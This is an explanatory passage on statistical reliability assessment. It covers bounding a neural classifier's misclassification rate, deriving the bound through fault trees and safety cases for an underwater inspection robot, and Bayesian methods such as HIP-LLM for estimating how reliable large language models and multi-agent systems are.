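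The number of tests needed depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version's λ is at most 0.0001 and 95% sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the two doubts never overlap, so the assessor can be at least 94% sure that the new version also meets the bound. To reach 99% confidence in a bound of 0.001, the new version must then pass 2,048 tests. If the assessor is instead 99.9% sure that the new version is no worse, 107 tests are enough. The frequentist calculation, which uses no such prior confidence, requires 4,603.

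Because a neural network's behaviour depends on all its weights together, showing that a new version is no worse requires comparing the two versions' answers. This comparison needs few labels. When both versions classify an image the same way, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the images on which they disagree can change λ.

For example, an engineer runs both versions on 100,000 unlabelled images collected in operation, and the versions disagree on 500. People label those 500 and find that the new version is right on 300, the old one on 150 and neither on 50. The estimated λ has therefore fallen by (300 − 150)/100,000 = 0.0015, with a standard error of about 0.0002. The engineer needed only 500 labels, instead of 100,000, to get good evidence of an improvement.

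If the two versions agree on all 100,000 images, the engineer needs no labels to be 95% confident that λ has risen by no more than 0.00003. This bound holds only for independent images from the same operational profile.

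## From a component's failure probability to a system safety argument

The examples so far have assumed a required bound on λ, such as 0.01. In a real project, engineers have to derive this bound from the harm that a wrong label could cause. A classifier is only software, so they need to trace how its mistakes affect the rest of the robot. Dong and colleagues propose a procedure for this and illustrate it with a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines.

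### Working back from harm to an error rate

The procedure starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Experts go through the design part by part and use guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no" to ask how each part could depart from what the designers intended. For the underwater robot, one item is the data sent from the object detector to the obstacle-avoidance and path-planning software. The study lists misclassification as a cause of a "wrong value" in these data. The consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to equipment, a collision or a failed inspection. The suggested remedies include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping as far away as possible when the classifier is uncertain. Remedies can create new safety requirements, so the team may have to repeat the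 study.

A HAZOP table is hard to use in a calculation because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore write out separate chains of events. Their published example starts with the misclassification of a piece of equipment and leads, through three intermediate events, to the robot losing its safe distance.

A fault tree combines such chains. The harmful event is at the top, failures of individual components are at the bottom, and logic gates connect them. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate requires all of them. For rare, independent failures, engineers add the probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate. They can calculate upwards from known component failure rates, or start with a tolerable risk at the top and divide it among the components.

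In an invented example, the robot may lose its safe distance in at most one mission in 1,000. The engineers reserve half of that allowance for faults such as a broken thruster, which leaves 0.0005 for misclassification. The robot encounters 10 pieces of equipment per mission. A wrong label leads to an unsafe approach only if a separate sonar alarm also fails, which it does in 1% of encounters. If the two failures are independent, the requirement is

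10 × λ × 0.01 ≤ 0.0005

so λ can be at most 0.005. Without a prior, this bound takes 598 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. If the alarm failed in 10% of encounters, λ could be at most 0.0005 and the engineers would need 5,990 tests. Improving the alarm may therefore be cheaper than improving the classifier.

### Choosing a tolerable risk

The figure at the top of the tree has to come from outside it. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators already use:

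- As low as reasonably practicable: after safety measures, the remaining risk must be as low as is reasonable given the cost and effort of reducing it further. The principle comes from British law.
- Globally at least equivalent: a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. French law requires this for railways.
- Substantially equivalent: a new medical device in the United States must be comparable to one already on the market.
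- Minimum endogenous mortality: a new system must not significantly increase the risk to the population group with the lowest natural death rate.

The study considers average human performance the most promising standard for many robots. By this standard, the underwater robot would have to do as well as the divers and remote operators who now carry out such inspections. But the study had no statistics on how often divers and operators cause accidents, so it sets no numerical target for the system and derives no required pmi. It urges manufacturers and operators to start collecting these data.

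A few records would not be enough. If divers had two incidents in 1,000 inspections, the estimated rate would be 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0002 to 0.007. This interval spans a factor of about 30, and the bound on λ would be equally uncertain because it is proportional to the target. The comparison would also have to cover the same conditions, since divers may stay out of the water when visibility is poor.

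### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a documented justification that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. British nuclear regulation requires one. Dong and colleagues write theirs in the claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) notation. The case starts with a top claim, which arguments break into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. If an argument depends on an assumption, the assumption becomes a side-claim that needs its own support.

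The safety argument builds on *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a report by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) for a defence laboratory. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Because this is vague, the first argument replaces it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its safety requirements. This step depends on a side-claim that a vehicle meeting those requirements would be safe enough. Further arguments use the fault tree to move from the whole vehicle to the object detector, and then to its classification function. There the claim becomes precise enough to state as a bound, namely that the probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is at most p_req, with a stated confidence.

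The argument for this last claim follows the steps of the cell-based model. Each assumption becomes a side-claim, which Dong and colleagues leave for each project to justify. The table lists some evidence a project could collect.

| Side-claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The data are enough to estimate r | The estimate stays the same as new labelled data arrive |
| The dataset represents the operational profile (OP) | Records from actual use show the same mix of conditions |
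| Every cell has one true label | People agree on the labels of several inputs from the same cell |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | People label a sample of inputs from empty cells |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Repeated photographs of one scene vary in this way |
| Estimates for different cells are independent | None, because the estimates share data |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from which balls are sampled | Repeated estimates for the same balls barely differ |

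The independence claim is false, so an engineer should replace it rather than look for evidence to support it. One option is to resample the dataset many times, repeat the whole calculation on each resample, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty. This would capture the correlations between OP estimates, but not the errors from wrongly labelled cells.

Setting out the assumptions like this makes them easier to challenge, but a complete diagram can still contain unsupported claims. Dong and colleagues describe their own safety case as complete "vertically", from the top claim down to the evidence, but incomplete "horizontally". The detector must locate an object, detect it in time and keep track of it, as well as classify it. The safety case has a place for each of the first three functions but no reliability model for any of them.

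### An underwater robot and a ground robot

The simulated robot follows a series of waypoints in a model of a laboratory wave tank, inspects objects and then docks. Its detector, the neural network YOLOv3, draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. It has to recognise six objects: the docking cage, a pipe, a floating ball, an oil barrel, a gas tank and a gas canister. The simulator adds random disturbances so that no two missions produce the same data.

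To estimate the pmi, Dong and colleagues compressed each image from 196,608 values to 8, drew balls with a radius of 0.06, and applied the weighted average from the image version of the model. To simplify the problem, they removed images with more than one label before estimating r. If they used this reduced dataset for the rest of the calculation, the result does not cover scenes that contain both a pipe and a gas tank.

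The second study used a physical wheeled robot, a Jackal, that recognises five kinds of road sign. Dong and colleagues trained detectors for both robots normally and adversarially. The next table gives the detectors' average precision on test images, which is 1 for a detector that finds every object without false alarms. A detection usually counts as correct only if both the label and the position of the box are right, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that 20% of labels are wrong.

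| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot, mean of six objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Ground robot, mean of five signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Cross sign | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |

The mean does not show the large differences between objects. Adversarial training hardly changed the score for the cross sign but almost halved it for the one-way sign. On the underwater robot, the docking cage fared worst, which matters because the robot has to find it at the end of every mission.

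Dong and colleagues plot the pmi and average cell unastuteness (ACU) of both robots against the number of balls sampled, but they print no values that an engineer could enter in a fault tree. They interpret the underwater robot's curves in the same way as those for CIFAR-10, where a fairly flat operational profile kept the pmi close to the ACU.

A lower pmi alone would not justify choosing the adversarially trained detector. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi but made the network worse on real test images. For the ground robot, an engineer would also have to explain why a detector that does much worse on one-way signs should be considered more reliable.

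The underwater study was run only in simulation. The Liverpool team had planned to demonstrate the method on two real underwater vehicles in its *SOLITUDE* project, which the defence laboratory funded from 2020 to 2022, but the journal paper lists tests in a physical wave tank as future work.

### Which mistakes count

Many wrong labels do no harm. If the underwater robot mistakes a gas canister for a gas tank, it may keep the same distance from either, but if it mistakes a pipe for the docking cage, it may drive into the pipe. Dong and colleagues would therefore count only safety-related mistakes in the pmi, so I(x) in the formula for λ would equal 1 only when the label is wrong and the mistake is dangerous.

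Counting only dangerous mistakes can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. One that mislabels 1% of inputs, with half of its mistakes dangerous, has a dangerous error rate of 0.5%. Another mislabels 2%, but only a tenth of its mistakes are dangerous, so its dangerous error rate is 0.2%.

Whether a mistake is dangerous may depend on more than the label. A robot can harmlessly mistake a pipe for the docking cage at 20 metres if it corrects itself by the time it is 5 metres away. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes an error, a single wrong answer, from a failure, in which the component can no longer perform its function at all. Between these extremes, an engineer has to decide how many wrong labels in a row the robot can tolerate.

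Suppose the robot acts on the majority label from three successive frames and λ is 0.01. If mistakes in different frames were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But the three frames show the same object from almost the same angle, so if the first label is wrong, the other two probably are too, and the true figure could be close to 1%.

### One input per object

To avoid treating successive frames as independent tests, Dong and colleagues define an input as the frame in which an object first appears, for example when it first covers more than a set number of pixels. Each encounter then counts once, however long the robot stays near the object.

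This definition changes what the pmi measures, so the OP must describe these first frames instead of everything the camera records. If the pixel threshold is low, the classifier has to label small, distant objects and will make more mistakes. A higher threshold makes classification easier but leaves the robot less time to react. If the detector reports an object in empty water, there is no first frame, so the pmi does not count the mistake.

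First frames are not necessarily independent either. In a tank with six objects, 500 missions could produce 3,000 first frames, just over the 2,995 needed to claim a λ below 0.001. But all of them would show the same six objects, so they could support a claim about that tank but would provide little evidence about pipes and barrels elsewhere.

### When two safeguards fail together

The fault tree example multiplied the classifier's error rate by the alarm's failure rate, which is correct only if the two failures are independent. In practice, the same conditions may cause both.

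Suppose 1% of encounters take place in dense clouds of silt and bubbles, where the classifier is wrong 30% of the time and the alarm fails 60% of the time. In all other encounters, the classifier is wrong 0.202% of the time and the alarm fails 0.404% of the time. Their overall rates are still 0.005 and 0.01, as in the original example. The probability that both fail in the same encounter is

0.01 × 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.00202 × 0.00404 = 0.0018

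Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.00005, which is 36 times too low, and the separate test results would not reveal the error. The actual risk over a mission of 10 encounters is about 0.018, or 18 times the allowance for the whole robot.

If the engineers know nothing about how the failures are related, they can only assume that the probability of both failing is no greater than 0.005, the smaller of the two rates. To establish the required 0.00005 directly, they would have to test the classifier and the alarm together. At 95% confidence, this takes 59,914 encounters in which the two never fail together.

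A very simple second safeguard can avoid this problem. Dong and colleagues cite a 2012 article by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby on systems with two channels, one of which is "possibly perfect". Suppose the engineers can justify 99% confidence that the alarm will never fail in the intended use. Both safeguards fail only if the classifier makes a mistake and the alarm is imperfect. Whether the alarm is imperfect does not depend on which object the robot meets next, so the probability that both fail is at most 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005. This equals the simple product but does not assume that the failures are independent.

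The 1% is now the probability that the alarm has any flaw at all, which is much harder to establish than a 1% failure rate. The claim has to cover the sensor as well as the software, so an alarm does not qualify if silt can block its sensor. A second image classifier would not qualify either.

### Standards and the case for a number

Dong and colleagues wrote that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components. ISO has since published *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of "the absence of unreasonable risk". That goal is qualitative, but ISO's draft of August 2024 also has clauses on metrics, thresholds and deriving safety requirements, where a measure such as the pmi could fit. ISO has listed the specification as due for revision since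 February 2026.

BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification to an object detector in a car, the same type of component as in the Liverpool studies. ISO's *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026) includes fault trees and Markov models among its methods for managing risk. Markov models describe how a system moves between working and failed states. To use either method quantitatively, an engineer needs a failure probability for every component that matters, including any classifier.

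Other recent work focuses on how to organise the argument. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, describe an assurance case that builds on the engineering models used to design the vehicle, a defence demonstrator. British nuclear regulators accepted a numerical claim about the Sizewell B software, and ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) examines whether existing regulation is suitable for machine learning.

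The main argument for probabilistic claims is that risk depends on both the severity and likelihood of harm. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* argues that if a learned component can contribute to a hazard, its error probability belongs in the risk analysis. It recommends using an upper bound on that probability, which is safer than the measured error rate. Dong and colleagues add that the apparent unpredictability of machine learning makes probabilistic claims necessary. Comparing the robot with human divers also requires a rate for the robot.

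λ describes the uncertainty about which image the robot will receive next. That uncertainty exists even though a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, which is the basis for the old objection that software does not fail at random.

A more serious objection is that the estimated failure probability may be wrong. Dong and colleagues list the difficulties of learning the OP from sparse data, finding the true labels, and knowing how inputs vary within a small region. In a fault tree, an estimate that depends on all three tasks looks the same as a thruster's failure rate based on years of records.

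For the normally trained MNIST network, the cell-based model's 97.5% upper bound on λ is at most 0.00064, while the test error is 0.0235. In the fault tree example, with independent failures, a λ of 0.00064 gives a risk of 0.000064 per mission, well below the 0.0005 allowed for misclassification. Using the test error instead gives 0.00235, nearly five times the allowance. An engineer would have to find out why the two figures differ before using either to approve the robot.

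## Applying the approach to large language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer requests in ordinary language instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. Their inputs don't divide naturally into a grid of cells, because two requests that differ by one word can mean opposite things. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the operational profile (OP) but doesn't use cells. Its method, HIP-LLM, groups tasks, tests the model on each group and weights the results by how often a user needs each kind of task.

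### Tasks, groups and weights

HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are independent draws from the OP. A task may take several related prompts, but each task must start in a new chat so that nothing carries over from the previous one. When n is 1, reliability is one minus the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

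A general-purpose language model has no specification, so the assessor has to decide what counts as a failure. This may be a failed unit test for code or an expert's objection for legal analysis. The reliability assessment holds only for the chosen definition of failure.

The groups have two levels. Domains, such as coding and reasoning, are broad, and the method treats them as independent, so failures in one do not change the assessor's beliefs about another. Each domain contains subdomains, such as basic Python and data science, whose success rates are related because they draw on the same skills. If subdomain j makes up a share Ωⱼ of the domain's tasks and the model succeeds on a fraction sⱼ of them, the domain's success rate is

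p = Σ Ωⱼ · sⱼ

A second set of weights combines the domains into a success rate for the whole model. The chance of n successes in a row is that rate to the power n.

### How one group informs another

Suppose the model gets C of N test tasks right in a subdomain. HIP-LLM treats the tests as independent, so C has a binomial distribution with success probability s. The prior has two layers:

s ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

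μ ~ Beta(a, b) and ν ~ Gamma(c, d)

Here μ is the typical success rate in the domain, and ν describes how closely the subdomains cluster around it. For given values of μ and ν, the expected success rate after testing is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding ν imaginary tasks, of which the model got a share μ right. With μ = 0.8 and ν = 20, a subdomain with 5 right answers out of 5 gets an estimate of 84%, and one with 900 out of 1,000 gets 89.8%. The prior pulls the small subdomain's estimate a long way towards the domain's typical rate but hardly changes the large one's.

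The assessor doesn't know μ and ν, but updates the estimates of both using the results from every subdomain in the domain. If a model does well on basic Python, the estimate of μ rises, and so does the estimate for a data science subdomain with few tests, an effect statisticians call partial pooling.

### A set of priors in place of one

Few assessors could justify exact values for the remaining parameters, a, b, c and d. HIP-LLM therefore gives each a range, repeats the calculation for many combinations of values, and reports the lowest and highest results. This is a form of imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions to represent a belief too vague for a single one. For any success rate t, the output is a lower and an upper posterior probability that the model's true success rate is at most t.

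The paper introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads in 3 of 10 flips. The prior is Beta(α, β), where α and β can each be anywhere from 1 to 3. The posterior mean is (3 + α) / (10 + α + β), which the paper gives as 0.31 to 0.38. The correct range is 0.29 to 0.43, because the mean is lowest when α = 1 and β = 3, and highest when α = 3 and β = 1.

The advice on turning beliefs into ranges contains a similar slip. For an assessor who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, the paper suggests ranges of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. But a = 8 with b = 4 gives an expected rate of 0.67, so these ranges include beliefs the assessor does not hold.

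Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) also works with a set of priors, but its set contains every distribution that fits the stated beliefs, including the two-point priors that give the most pessimistic results. HIP-LLM's set contains only smooth distributions from one family, and assuming that shape can greatly lower the estimated pfd. For example, Beta priors with both parameters between 1 and 3 have means from 0.25 to 0.75, but after 1,000 failure-free tests they all give an expected pfd between 0.1% and 0.3%. In CBI, an assessor who states only that the expected pfd is at most 0.75 still has a bound of 0.75 after the same tests.

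Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the lower end of their range a worst-case estimate, but it is the worst case only within the chosen family. Even within that family, the estimate may be too favourable, because the program tries 160 combinations per domain and can miss the extremes.

### One model, two users

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a model on 200 summaries and 50 spreadsheet formulas, and the model gets 190 summaries and 40 formulas right. With ν fixed at 20 for simplicity and μ anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the expected success rate is between 91.8% and 94.5% for summaries, and between 74.3% and 82.9% for formulas.

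| | Lawyer | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of summaries | 90% | 20% |
| Share of formulas | 10% | 80% |
| Success on the next task | 90.1% to 93.4% | 77.8% to 85.2% |
| Ten successes in a row | 35% to 50% | 8% to 20% |

The model and the test results are the same for both users, yet the two ranges do not overlap. Each range reflects only uncertainty about the prior. HIP-LLM also includes the sampling uncertainty from the 250 tests by reporting whole distributions.

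### Tests on four models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, using four public benchmarks. MBPP has basic Python problems, and DS-1000 has data science problems. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice reading questions from high school exams. The MBPP test had 257 problems. Each dataset's weight is proportional to its size, so the weights imply roughly 1,000 problems for DS-1000 and 7,200 questions for BoolQ and RACE-H together.

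The table shows the share of right answers. The last row applies the paper's weights to these shares.

| | Weight | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.0% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 | 11.9% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ | 41.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H | 44.0% | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
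| Weighted success rate | | 79.8% | 68.1% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Even at a success rate of 81.2%, the chance of ten successes in a row is only about 12%. A 90% chance would require a success rate of 99%.

The paper's description of its plots does not match this table. It puts every model's chance of success on the next task between about 80% and 87%, with GPT-4o close behind Sonnet 4.5 and the other two lower. In the table, GPT-4o is last by more than 11 points, and Haiku 3.5 ties with Sonnet. The published ranking therefore should not be relied on until someone reruns the calculation. GPT-4o's score on RACE-H is also odd, since the smaller version of the model scored 27 points higher. This may reflect a fault in the test, such as answers in a format that the scoring program could not read.

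Taken at face value, that low score shows how much the OP can matter. GPT-4o succeeds on 87% of a user's reading tasks if 10% of them are RACE-H questions, but on 59% if 90% are. For Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, HIP-LLM was compared with three methods that each use a single prior. With between 100 and 1,000 tests per subdomain and the correct OP, HIP-LLM's posterior medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, and those of the other methods from 57.5% to 58.0%. The results printed for ten times as many tests are inconsistent. HIP-LLM's medians with the correct OP are all below 58.0%, but its 90% interval starts at 58.3%, and a median cannot lie outside such an interval. In the same larger test, the other three methods came closer to the true rate with a wrong OP than with the correct one. This could happen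 by chance in a single simulated dataset, and it would take many repetitions to show which method is more accurate.

The choice of scoring rule made little difference in the one case the paper tried. When Sonnet 4.5 had three attempts at each MBPP problem instead of one, its success rate rose from 47.1% to 49.4%, or six more problems out of 257. (The single-attempt figure is 45.0% in the main results.)

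### What improves on the classifier method

HIP-LLM avoids several faults of the cell-based model. Its test items come with answers or unit tests, so the model's own majority answer never has to be treated as the correct one. Each group enters the weighted sum only once, so the profile is not counted twice. HIP-LLM also carries the uncertainty about related groups through to the final figure, whereas the cell-based model assumed errors in different cells were independent.

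The method achieves this by going back to ordinary testing. It resembles the approach Pietrantuono and colleagues used for web services. Its main additions are partial pooling and the set of priors, neither of which makes the test items more like real requests.

The experiments base the OP on the size of each benchmark, which does not reflect anyone's actual use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say this is a stand-in and mention OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT as a better starting point. Correct weights would still leave a mismatch between the benchmark and actual use within each group. A programmer's Python tasks may be harder than those in MBPP, and a model may have seen the benchmark's answers in training. The reported range does not widen to account for either problem.

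Many real requests also have no answer key, so a person or another language model has to judge the response. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of good answers and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. A model that fails on 1% of tasks will seem to fail on 2.9%. Running more tests will make this estimate more precise but won't correct the error the judge introduces.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out a research plan for these problems. One part returns to local robustness. Users can word and lay out the same request in many ways, and Zhao cites an experiment in which formatting changes that kept the meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. He proposes estimating how often the users in question choose each wording, then using those frequencies to average the failures across wordings. He warns against counting this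 variation again if the test sample already contains it.

Zhao's example is a customer-support model that a company will accept only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not meet the requirement. Twelve serious failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures. At the same failure rate, roughly 1,400 conversations would bring the bound below 2.5%. Zhao presents the plan as a proposal that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

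*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a simpler method, treating each response as an independent trial and applying the binomial formula to repeated calls. This is easier to run and check. However, asking the same questions many times measures how much the answers vary, and provides little evidence about how the model would answer questions outside the test.

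### When tasks share a conversation

HIP-LLM assumes a fresh chat for every task, but people often continue in the same one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the effect by asking 300 BoolQ questions in one session. They then raised the BoolQ success rate in their calculation from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%, saw the results shift smoothly, and concluded that the method was robust to memory. But the calculation still treated every task as independent, so it tested the effect of a higher success rate rather than of dependence between tasks.

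*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, deals with dependence directly by adding a hidden Markov model. In this model, a session is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own success rate for each subdomain. After every task, the session may move to another state with some fixed probability. The states have no preset meaning, and the program infers them from the order of successes and failures. The researchers report that ignoring this order may make reliability estimates overconfident.

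Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model succeeds on 98% of tasks in 90% of sessions and on half of tasks in the other 10%. Its overall success rate is 93.2%. An engineer who tests ten sessions of ten tasks and treats the 100 results as independent will calculate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The true standard error is 5.0 points because results within a session are correlated, so the 100 tasks estimate the success rate only about as precisely as 25 independent ones would.

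### Systems of several agents

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies HIP-LLM to agents, language models that each carry out one step of a larger job. The system finds a chemical's page on a European regulator's website and lists its official hazard codes. Three different models read the same page, and a program keeps the codes that most of them report. The team tested nine substances ten times each and specified an operational profile in which 80% of requests concern substances with two or more codes.

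The table gives the range of the estimated failure probability. The middle column counts every call as an independent test, while the last column counts each substance once.

| | By call | By substance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |

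Voting protected the system against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. If the voting program failed 5% of the time, most of voting's advantage over Gemini would disappear. When the results are grouped by substance, the ranges are too wide to distinguish voting from GPT-5-mini. These wide ranges better reflect the uncertainty, because ten runs on one page mostly repeat the same test.

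The study also shows how partial pooling behaves with very little evidence. On the two substances with a single hazard code, no model failed in about 20 runs. The upper ends of their ranges still differ, from 7.6% for GPT-5-mini to 13.7% for Qwen, because Qwen had failed often on the other substances. This influence is sensible if both groups need the same skill, but Tunctürk and colleagues caution that these figures reflect the priors and the other group's failures. The study also grouped substances by the number of codes in the official record. A user would not know that number before asking, so a log of real requests could not supply the weights without some substitute for it.

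The vote failed only once, when a server error removed one model and one of the remaining two left out a code, a situation the calculation did not account for. For agents that act on their own, for example by changing files or placing orders, Zhao suggests treating a whole mission as one test and counting harmful side effects as failures even when the final answer is right. He leaves a full method for such systems to future research.
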